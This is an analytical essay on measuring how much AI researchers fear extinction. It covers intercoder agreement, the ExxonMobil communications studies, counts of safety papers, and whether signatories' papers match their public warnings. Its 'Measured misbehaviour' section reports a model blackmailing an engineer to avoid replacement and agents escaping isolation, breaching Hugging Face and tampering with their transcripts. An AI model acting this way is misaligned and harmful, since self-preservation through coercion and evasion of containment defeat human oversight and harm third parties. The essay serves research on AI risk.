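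### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders each read the same 200 texts and decide whether each one mentions existential risk:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 18 | 11 |
| **First coder: no** | 11 | 160 |

The two coders agree on 178 texts, or 89%. Two people who said "no" to nearly everything would also agree most of the time, even without reading the texts, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder said "yes" to 29 texts (14.5%) and "no" to the other 85.5%. If they had assigned those answers at random, both would have said "yes" to about 2% of the texts (0.145 × 0.145) and "no" to about 73% (0.855 × 0.855), so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

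Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond luck, divided by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.89 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often want about 0.8 before they rely on a category, so these coders should probably rewrite their rules and try again.

The rarer a category is, the more misleading raw agreement becomes. If the coders had each said "yes" to half of the texts and still agreed on 89%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.78. Now suppose each coder finds four texts that mention existential risk, but they have none in common. Kappa is then slightly below zero, even though they agree on 192 of the 200 texts, or 96%, because all of those are texts in which neither coder found a mention.

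Disagreement in a rare category can also change the main reported figure. In the table, each coder flags 14.5% of texts as mentioning existential risk, but not always the same texts. The share is 9% if the team counts only the texts that both coders flagged, and 20% if it counts those that either flagged.

### Where one worry ends and another begins

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL used content analysis of the survey's written answers to find that 3.4% of researchers worry most about existential risk. One team member read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes, or categories, which the team discussed and revised into a final set of 51. They give no figure for intercoder agreement, so readers can't tell how many answers a second coder would have categorized differently.

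Some of the category boundaries look hard to apply. The paper separates "malicious use" (intentional harm) from "misuse" (incorrect or inappropriate use). Its example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which many coders would have called malicious. These are the two largest categories, so the order of researchers' top worries may partly depend on how the coder distinguished them.

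The same is true of fears about AI itself, which the team divided among several codes:

| Code | Share of answers | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans go extinct |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI makes high-stakes decisions and may not be aligned with our interests |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI is "the most interesting one" |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
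| Disempowerment | 1.0% | More capable AI eventually disempowers humans |

Together these five codes cover between 4.0% and 12.0% of answers. The share is 12.0% if no answer received more than one of them, and 4.0% if every answer with any of them also received the code for alignment and control.

The true share is probably nearer 12% than 4%. The published shares for all the codes add up to roughly 137%, so the average answer had about 1.4 codes, and most answers can only have had one. Fears of extinction and of losing control may have appeared together more often than other worries did, which would make the true share somewhat lower.

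Whether to combine the codes depends on what we want to know. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so anyone comparing the two surveys should include at least some of the answers on disempowerment. But the person who found AGI "the most interesting" worry may not have been thinking of a catastrophe. A writer can make researchers sound worried by combining all five codes and reporting "up to 12%", or relaxed by reporting 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues could settle much of this by publishing how many answers carried at least one of the five codes.

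### What ExxonMobil told different audiences

The best model for comparing public statements with papers comes from climate research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared the oil company's scientific papers and internal documents with its "advertorials" in The New York Times, which were paid advertisements written like opinion articles. Supran and Oreskes coded whether each of 187 documents acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans, serious, and solvable.

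The table shows the results on whether climate change is real and human-caused. The last column leaves out documents that took no position.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. Doubt that people can solve the problem appeared in 64% of all the advertorials and 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. A typical peer-reviewed publication had 21 citations, while the advertorials reached millions of readers. The researchers concluded that the company had contributed "quietly to the science and loudly to raising doubts about it".

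One coding rule had a large effect on the results for the internal documents. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, first concluded in 1990 that warming was real and in 1995 that humans were causing it. Supran and Oreskes therefore treated earlier doubts as reasonable and did not count them against a document. All but two of the internal documents date from before the 1990 report. Without this rule, the share that plainly acknowledged human-caused warming falls from 80% to 17%, and most of the rest both acknowledge and doubt it. The rule is sensible because the science was unsettled at the time. A study of AI would need a similar rule for a 2015 paper that called AGI remote, but there are no equivalent dates to base it on.

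One author coded all the documents, and both coded a random 36 of them separately. They agreed on 89% of the overall positions about the cause of warming and 89% of those about its seriousness. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.85 for cause and 0.77 for seriousness. Alpha was probably lower for seriousness because 117 of the 187 documents took no position on it, compared with 59 on cause, which made chance agreement more likely.

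### The company's objections

ExxonMobil paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she objected that the investigators and a graduate student who worked with them did the coding, when coders should ideally not know a study's purpose. Two years before the study came out, Oreskes tweeted that "of course" Exxon had misled the public.

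In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, complained to the journal that had published the study. He said it covered only a tiny fraction of the advertorials, drawn from a collection compiled by Greenpeace, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He also objected to the comparison of Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's research, because the two companies did not merge until 1999.

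Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that the relevant set was bound to be small because at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change. They added that they had named the company behind each advertisement and that the merged company had inherited responsibility for both Exxon and Mobil. They also cited a 1983 report in which Mobil warned that burning fossil fuels could raise the Earth's temperature. Mobil therefore knew of the concern before it ran its advertisements, so the contrast does not rest only on comparing one company's scientists with another's publicists.

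For *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran, Oreskes and eight assistants searched much more widely and screened 1,448 advertisements. Of the advertorials from the original period, 1989 to 2004, that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the first sample. Over all years the share was 51%. Swarup was right that the first sample was incomplete. Including the missing advertisements made the contrast somewhat smaller, but it was still far too large to be an accident of sampling.

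Neuendorf's point about the coders is a good one, regardless of who paid for it. Two coders who share a strong opinion can agree with each other and both be biased, so a high alpha doesn't rule out bias. In their reply in the journal, the authors point out that ExxonMobil hired her and that her review was never peer reviewed, but they don't address this problem. The danger is at least as great with AI risk, because many of the people interested enough to code hundreds of texts already have a view. A team could reduce it by hiring outsiders as coders, cutting the relevant passages out of the documents and shuffling them, so that the coders don't know whether a paragraph came from a paper or an open letter.

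A difference between documents also does not by itself show that anyone set out to mislead. Supran and Oreskes had other evidence of intent: internal plans from the late 1980s that aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. Outsiders have seen little comparable material from frontier AI companies. If a content analysis found that these companies' executives sound calmer in interviews than in technical reports, the executives might be hiding their fears or answering easier questions.

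### Why the climate-consensus counts transfer poorly

In 2004, Oreskes read climate abstracts to measure how far scientists agreed that people are warming the planet. John Cook, Dana Nuccitelli and colleagues did a larger count in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), sorting 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011. Of these, 32.6% endorsed the view that people are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position.

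Leaving out the abstracts that stated no position was reasonable in that case. The team also asked scientists to rate their own papers. Of the papers they rated, 62% endorsed human-caused warming and 2% rejected it, according to a conference poster by Cook and colleagues. Many authors had evidently taken a position in the paper but not in the abstract. Anyone who counts mentions of AI risk should therefore read more than abstracts.

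With AI, leaving out papers that don't mention extinction could produce a false consensus. Suppose that of 1,000 AI papers, 36 warn of extinction, 4 dismiss it and 960 don't mention it. Of the 40 that take a position, 90% warn of extinction. But people who think the idea is silly seldom write papers about it, so the 90% mostly reflects who chose to write about it. It would be just as wrong to treat the other 960 papers as evidence that their authors aren't worried.

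The climate studies also concerned warming that had already happened, and scientists could take measurements that bore on its cause. No one can observe a future AI system, so a researcher who shows that a current model resists being switched off in a test still has to extrapolate from there to human extinction. Agreement among 97% of AI papers on the subject would be agreement on a forecast, which is much weaker evidence than agreement on the cause of something that has happened.

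A yes-or-no code also hides how likely a researcher thinks an outcome is. A researcher who gives extinction a 2% chance and one who gives it a 60% chance could both write that AI "could cause human extinction", and a coder would put them in the same category. Climate papers raise a milder version of this problem. Cook's team explains on Skeptical Science that its count included papers that don't say how much of the warming humans have caused. For AI, a codebook should at least separate "possible" from "likely" and record any probability an author gives.

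Choosing papers by keyword can bring in irrelevant ones, in both climate and AI research. Valid Science's *Climate consensus research is the worst, most invalid research ever published*, a very hostile newsletter article, complains that a 2021 count included a paper on solvents for revealing fingerprints because its abstract mentioned global warming. One such paper doesn't overturn a consensus count. But a search for "alignment" would also find papers on matching DNA sequences, and one for "safety" would find work on driverless cars, so someone has to remove irrelevant papers before counting.

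### Computers as coders

Reading thousands of papers by hand is slow, so several teams have tried to automate some of the work. The UCL team tried topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words or meanings they share, but found the results unhelpful and went back to coding by hand. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, had more success with a topic model of 180 ExxonMobil texts. The model helped show which subjects the company stressed in public and which it avoided. A topic model can find texts about extinction, but it is much less useful for telling whether an author fears extinction or thinks the idea is nonsense.

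A large language model can apply a codebook to each text, as a human coder does. Its results are hard to interpret unless the team knows how often it misses relevant texts and how often it flags irrelevant ones. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 papers (3%) warn of extinction. If the model correctly flags 90% of these (270) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700 (485), it classifies about 95% of the papers correctly. But it flags 7.6% of all the papers instead of 3%, and nearly two thirds of those it flags do not warn of extinction.

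If the team knows the model's detection rate and false-alarm rate, it can correct the reported share. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from that share and divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (7.55% − 5%) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 3%. To estimate the two rates, people have to code a random sample by hand, and the sample must include enough papers that do warn of extinction. The team has to estimate the rates separately for papers and for public statements, because a model that gave 5% false alarms on papers and 1% on interviews would create a gap between the two even where none existed.

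### Following the same people before and after they sign

Wilfley and colleagues compared OpenAI's web articles with 180 publications that its staff wrote or co-wrote. Words such as "ethics" and "ethical" appeared in 3.8% of the articles and 17.2% of the publications. The team interprets this as a sign that OpenAI uses such language mainly with academic readers. That may be right, but research papers are usually much longer than web articles, so any given word is more likely to appear in them. Outside researchers also co-wrote 13 of the 30 publications that the team examined most closely, including two of the three that used such words most. The difference could therefore come partly from authorship rather than audience.

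A study of AI risk could avoid this problem by following individuals. The team could take 100 researchers who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and match each with a non-signer by field, seniority, employer and number of papers. It would then collect what all 200 wrote and said in the two years before the statement and the two years after. Because the signers all endorsed the same sentence, the coders would need each person's own words from interviews, talks and essays. They would apply the same codebook to these and to the papers.

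Comparing signatories with matched researchers who didn't sign is essential because the whole field changed during those years. Suppose signatories mention extinction in 4% of their papers before May 2023 and in 10% afterwards, while the share among the matched researchers rises from 2% to 6%. Then 4 points of the signatories' 6-point increase probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, and only the other 2 points might have something to do with signing. Even these wouldn't show that signing changed what people wrote, since some may have signed because they had recently become more worried.

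Matching signatories with colleagues who didn't sign would be imperfect. Struckman and Kupiec note that the Future of Life Institute personally asked the first few hundred experts to sign its pause letter. If other organisers do the same, signatories differ from their colleagues before they sign, because the organisers chose people they expected to agree. People who were asked and refused would make a better comparison, if the organisers were willing to name them.

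The team would also have to choose papers in which an author could reasonably have discussed risk, without first checking whether they did. Papers with many authors are hard to interpret, because one worried signatory among ten authors may have had no say over the conclusion. Limiting the study to papers that the signatory led would help, but it would also shrink the sample. If each of the 100 signatories had led five relevant papers in each period, 4% would be only 20 papers, and a few coding mistakes could alter the result.

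Even in relevant papers, a contradiction would be much more informative than an omission. If a researcher told an interviewer that AI would probably kill everyone, but wrote in a paper published the same year that this was very unlikely, both texts would address the same question and the difference would need an explanation.

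## What the technical and peer-reviewed literature says about risk

Very few AI papers mention human extinction. Nobody has yet tracked what signatories of public warnings wrote before and after they signed, but several teams have counted safety papers or reviewed their contents. They found researchers working mostly on nearer problems. This fits the view that public warnings overstate the field's concern. If they do, extinction should be rare even in papers where researchers could easily bring it up. But researchers tend to choose problems they can make progress on, so their topics don't reliably show what they fear.

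### How much AI research concerns safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, has the broadest count. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The annual total more than quadrupled over that period.

ETO has since released data for 2019 to 2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new share for safety, but other ETO figures allow a rough estimate. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO lists as 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 safety articles. The announcement also counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, of which just under 3% concerned safety. ETO had also revised its database in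 the meantime, so the difference between 2% and 3% may not all be growth.

Both figures are on the high side. ETO found no authoritative definition of safety research, so it also counts related work, including work on security. Its software also includes some irrelevant articles.

Safety research has grown much faster at the leading machine-learning conferences. According to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts, safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2019, and 8.3% of those accepted by ICML and ICLR in 2026. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest safety topic over the whole period. Only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers were about scheming and deception by AI systems.

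A small share of AI publications on safety can support opposite conclusions. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were on safety, and treated this as neglect of a serious danger. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could cite the same figure to show that most researchers have other priorities.

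### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. In November 2023 they searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened the 2,783 results first by title and abstract, then by full text.

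One review sorted 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some of the training labels are wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and a few on existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that "only a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing a risk.

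The search terms explain part of this result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for the word brings in many papers on that topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept only papers whose authors gave a need for safe AI as a motive, but that motive covers risks ranging from misread road signs to human extinction. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. The review still shows that AI safety research is not mainly about extinction.

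Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's newer review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), avoids some of these problems. It compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, all retrieved by July 2025. Most of the safety papers came from a list of 35 organisations and other researchers known for safety work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so people worried about catastrophe should be well represented.

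Even here, authors most often wrote about misspecified systems, a category that includes poor modelling choices, overfitting to a particular dataset and faulty benchmarks. "Catastrophic" was one of the words that most clearly separated the safety papers from the ethics papers, and recursively self-improving agents appeared almost only in the safety papers, but neither catastrophe nor self-improvement was a leading subject.

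One of the two authors did all the sorting, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. The sorting also relied only on titles and abstracts, and abstracts can omit opinions, as the climate count by Cook and colleagues showed. For example, a safety researcher could explain in the introduction that a method matters because of a possible AI takeover, but not mention this in the abstract.

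### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the same two databases for existential risk and found a very different literature. On 27 September 2024 they looked for papers that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They got 233 results, removed 45 duplicates, and screened the abstracts and then the full papers, which cut the remaining 188 to 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81, using a shared coding sheet.

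They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many authors defined AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable proportion tied the loss of human control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous. These authors tended to assume that a machine would reach such a state, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed this for decades. They also switched from discussing AI to discussing AGI without defining AGI.

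Numerical forecasts were very common. Alexey Turchin, for example, gave a 5% probability of AGI within a few years and assumed that human-level AI would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Several papers repeated the 2061 date from the first AI Impacts survey. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make a guess look like a measurement and turn its author into an "expert". They also object to reassuring numbers. According to the review, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini speculated that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%.

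The most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers cover the chips, data centres, money and political conditions on which AI development depends. These determine how quickly AI can improve, so a forecast of runaway improvement that ignores them is seriously incomplete. In one of the exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that progress in hardware was slowing, that research was becoming less productive, and that predictions of a singularity are "extraordinary claims" that need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence".

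The review's selection of papers is narrower than it first appears. The search string doesn't include "superintelligence", "misalignment" or "loss of control", so it could miss a paper that uses those terms instead. The reviewers also dropped papers that mention existential risk only briefly. That makes sense for studying arguments, but it excludes authors who gave the danger a cautious sentence or two, leaving only those who built a whole paper around it.

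The remaining authors aren't a sample of AI researchers either. Bareis and colleagues describe the debate as dominated by computer scientists and some analytical philosophers, but several of their most striking examples come from outside those fields. One is an article by Enrico Beltramini that applies the ideas of the theologian Romano Guardini to "evil machines", and another proposes humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs". A machine-learning researcher who fears extinction could agree that these examples are weak but have different reasons for that fear.

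The criteria are harder to check than the selection. The review has no rule for when a claim counts as unsubstantiated, and it doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed. It gives results as "many", "some" or "almost no" papers, so a reader can't tell whether the claims about sentience come from 15 papers or 50. The team has published the list of 81 papers, so someone else could count how many make each claim.

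Some of the questions the reviewers recommend asking of any paper are about tone or motive, such as whether the author uses dramatic imagery or stands to gain from drawing attention to AI. Either is a good reason to read carefully, but an alarming paper can still be right. The reviewers also quote Leonard Dung's conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, but they don't go through his premises.

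Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers must prioritise. This goes further than their evidence, which shows that many authors in the indexed literature up to September 2024 argued poorly for the danger. Better arguments may exist elsewhere. The research institute Human-IST goes further still in its summary, reporting a "complete lack of interdisciplinarity" in the sample, although the paper lists exceptions.

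The review also covers only 81 papers. ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles in six years, more than 500 times as many. The two sources cover different databases and years, so the ratio is rough, but the papers that Bareis and colleagues criticise are clearly not what most safety researchers write.

### When conferences asked about consequences

Ordinary machine-learning papers used to contain almost nothing about harm of any kind. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, analyzed 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. Most of the papers justified their work by its performance, efficiency or novelty. Only 15% connected it to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it could do harm. Researchers knew by then that AI could discriminate or invade privacy, but they rarely discussed even those dangers in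 these papers, so the absence of extinction reveals little about whether they thought it was a risk.

NeurIPS tried to change this in 2020 by requiring a statement of broader impact in every paper. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) analysed a sample of these statements and found that researchers wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, often in general terms. The statements are better evidence of researchers' views than silence, because the conference asked everyone the same question, but that question was about the consequences of each researcher's own work. Someone who thinks AI as a whole could end in catastrophe may see no link between that risk and a slightly faster way to train image classifiers.

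The requirement lasted a year, and since 2021 NeurIPS has instead used a checklist that includes a question about whether authors discuss negative effects on society. They may answer that the question doesn't apply. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors without any particular concern can paste in a standard sentence saying that nothing needs highlighting. Counting these statements is therefore a poor way to measure worry, because most of them will be that standard sentence.

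### Signatories and their own papers

Some signatories of public warnings have also written about the danger in papers. In September 2026, 22 authors posted *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz, who signed the extinction statement, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Most of the others work at universities or research institutes.

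The paper is about an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement compresses years of progress into months or less. It discusses what could prevent this, including shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months.

Diminishing returns are another obstacle, because easy discoveries run out and each further advance takes more work. The paper uses a number, r, to compare this growing difficulty with the growth of the automated research workforce. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within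 about 18 months.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on computing power is mixed and that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress. But their argument avoids several of the faults that Bareis and colleagues found in the older papers, because it doesn't assume conscious machines and it accounts for material limits. Thorstad could still object that estimates from three research areas fall far short of extraordinary evidence.

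Extinction comes up in one carefully hedged sentence, which states that loss of control could potentially lead to catastrophic outcomes, including at the extreme "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The same phrase appears in the *Science* article by Bengio and colleagues, and at least six people worked on both texts. Neither text gives a probability.

| Person | In public | In a paper |
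|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed the extinction statement; told the BBC in 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years | Extinction is a possible extreme outcome, with no probability |
| Jack Clark | Gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system can create its successor without human help | Full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously" |
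| Andrew Barto | Signed the extinction statement | The same 2026 paper; earlier research on how systems learn from rewards |
| Demis Hassabis | Signed the extinction statement | A 2024 paper on predicting the structure of biological molecules, with nothing on extinction |
| Yann LeCun | Called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." | A 2022 design for autonomous machines, with nothing on extinction |

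Clark's forecast in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* is much more definite than the paper he helped to write, and Hinton is also more definite in interviews. This doesn't show that either exaggerates in public, because a paper with 22 authors can contain only what all of them will accept. Clark's 60% may have been too high for some and too low for others. Pachocki's public appeal for "extreme caution", reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) a few weeks before the paper came out, is close to the paper in substance.

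Barto's signature seems at odds with his research on reinforcement learning but not with the 2026 paper, so the result depends on which paper is compared with it. The *Science* article and the 2026 paper are also unusual because they are written for policymakers and end with recommendations, which makes them in some ways similar to open letters. They show that the signatories are willing to defend their concern at length and with references, but they can't show that the concern also appears in the signatories' technical research. It plainly doesn't appear in Hassabis's protein work.

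LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine that plans its actions with an internal model of the world. Its basic drives would be built in and unchangeable, partly to stop its behaviour from drifting. This is the technical side of his public argument that engineers can design safe objectives into advanced AI. But he did not test whether the built-in drives would keep a very capable system safe. His public confidence that there is no threat therefore goes beyond what he has demonstrated in print, just as Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate goes beyond what Hinton has. The paper does not mention extinction, but nobody takes this as a sign that LeCun secretly fears it, and we should not assume such a fear in other researchers who leave it out and whose opinions we don't know.

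### What silence can show

Researchers can have practical reasons for leaving extinction out of a paper. Conferences limit the main text to eight or nine pages, and most authors need all of them for their method and results. Reviewers ask for evidence behind every claim, so a speculative paragraph can only lower the paper's score. Most papers also answer a narrow technical question.

The hardest obstacle is that the systems in question don't exist yet and there is little theory about them, so a worried author may have no result to report. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

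When a technical paper doesn't mention extinction, that is usually weak evidence about whether the researcher who wrote it is worried. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a researcher is worried about extinction, and that worried researchers mention it in 3% of their technical papers and unworried ones in 1%. One paper that doesn't mention it should lower the 50% to 49.5%. Ten such papers would lower it only to about 45%, even if we treat each as independent evidence.

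Now suppose the paper is about the long-term future of AI, and that 80% of worried authors would mention extinction in such a paper, compared with 20% of the others. If the paper doesn't mention it, the chance that its author is worried falls from 50% to 20%. An omission is informative when a worried author would probably have mentioned the risk. Reviews of safety research are therefore better evidence than counts of all AI papers. A count limited to papers on future capabilities would be better still, but nobody has yet published one.

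### The case for less confidence

The opposite argument starts from the same obstacles. If researchers have worried about a danger for decades and still can't produce evidence that satisfies a reviewer, perhaps they should be less sure of it. Scientists regularly publish forecasts of the climate in 2100 or the path of an asteroid because they have tested models to work from. Hostile review is one of the main ways scientists find their mistakes, and beliefs that people pass on only in conversation don't go through it.

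I find much of this persuasive as a complaint about precision.

An author who can't say how an AI catastrophe would unfold, or what would count as evidence against the idea, has little basis for putting its probability at 30% rather than 3%. The lack of a tested model doesn't justify an estimate of zero either. If Conitzer is right that nobody has a good framework for predicting what self-improving AI would do, confident dismissals of the risk are as poorly supported as confident warnings.

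Some evidence is not public. METR assessed for Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful because it might help competitors. Readers can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen, but they also can't assume that the literature includes all the evidence that exists.

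### Measured misbehaviour

Since 2025, companies have published results that bear on part of the argument. The technical report that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes one test. Testers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails indicated that its replacement shared its values.

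Philosophers had predicted for years that an AI system might resist replacement to pursue its goals. In one test, a model facing replacement resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it little choice except to accept replacement or blackmail someone, so the 84% isn't an estimate of how often it would do this in ordinary use. In a follow-up a month later, Anthropic found that the model blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (7%). This difference makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting.

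The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened without researchers inventing a dilemma for the AI agents involved. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how AI systems could get around the measures meant to contain them.

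Authors who write about loss of control can now start from recorded behaviour, whereas those covered by the Bareis review often started from an assumption about machine consciousness. Predicting extinction from that behaviour still requires extrapolation. The agents did real damage, but people found out and stopped them, and the records can't show whether people could detect and stop a much more capable system. Companies usually publish reports of this behaviour on their own websites, so a search of Web of Science and Scopus would miss most of them.

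## Whether interests push public statements up or down

Frontier companies publish much of the newest evidence of AI misbehaviour, and they have a large financial stake in how people react to it. Critics disagree about whether financial interests make public statements more or less alarming. Some think warnings of extinction advertise a product's power and invite rules that favour large firms, which would be a reason to discount the warnings. Others think investors, regulators and employers press people to sound calmer than they are, which would be a reason to discount reassurance.

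The first charge is partly that warnings about AI risk serve as advertising, since a technology that could end humanity could presumably also do a lot of paid work. The other part is regulatory capture. A large firm can gain from a rule that imposes a fixed cost on every developer, because the cost takes a larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion. If a law made every developer buy a $20 million safety audit, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

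### Which companies warn

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement in 2023. Elon Musk, who now controls xAI, had already been warning about AI for years. The heads of most other large technology firms dismissed the risk or avoided the subject. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", but its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

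If warnings about AI risk were simply good advertising for AI, Nvidia should warn loudly, because it sells the chips that most developers use. People who say companies warn out of self-interest can answer that rules on frontier models would protect established developers but reduce Nvidia's sales, and would be especially awkward for Meta, which let anyone download its models. If every company says what serves its interests, comparing their statements can't prove the self-interest explanation wrong.

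The companies' responses to actual rules are more informative. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions from developers of the most expensive models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Altman had asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A company using fear to obtain licensing rules would be unlikely to argue against them, though it might oppose rules it hadn't helped to write.

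The founders' histories suggest another explanation, that people who already thought AI would be both powerful and dangerous were more likely to start a company to build it. In 2011, when DeepMind had no product to sell, its co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century.

The division persisted into 2026. In January Huang complained on a podcast that "doomer" stories were hurting the industry, and said executives who ask governments for regulation have a conflict of interest. When Amodei called in September for slower progress, Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him within days. Business Standard reports that Musk wanted developers to review one another's models before release, while Hassabis wanted a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. The article mentions nobody from Nvidia or Meta, but Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed *Pacing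 the Frontier* in July, so Meta is no longer clearly one of the companies that dismiss the risk.

At most of these firms, people's interests and beliefs would lead them to make the same public statements, so we can't tell which is responsible by comparing the two. Better evidence comes from people who warn about AI risk but have no frontier model to sell, and from executives who kept speaking publicly as their interests changed.

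### Signatories with no model to sell

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied early signatories of the 2023 pause letter for a course paper that was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Most of the early signatories they reached were academics. Contributors came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. Interviewees approved how the paper presented them.

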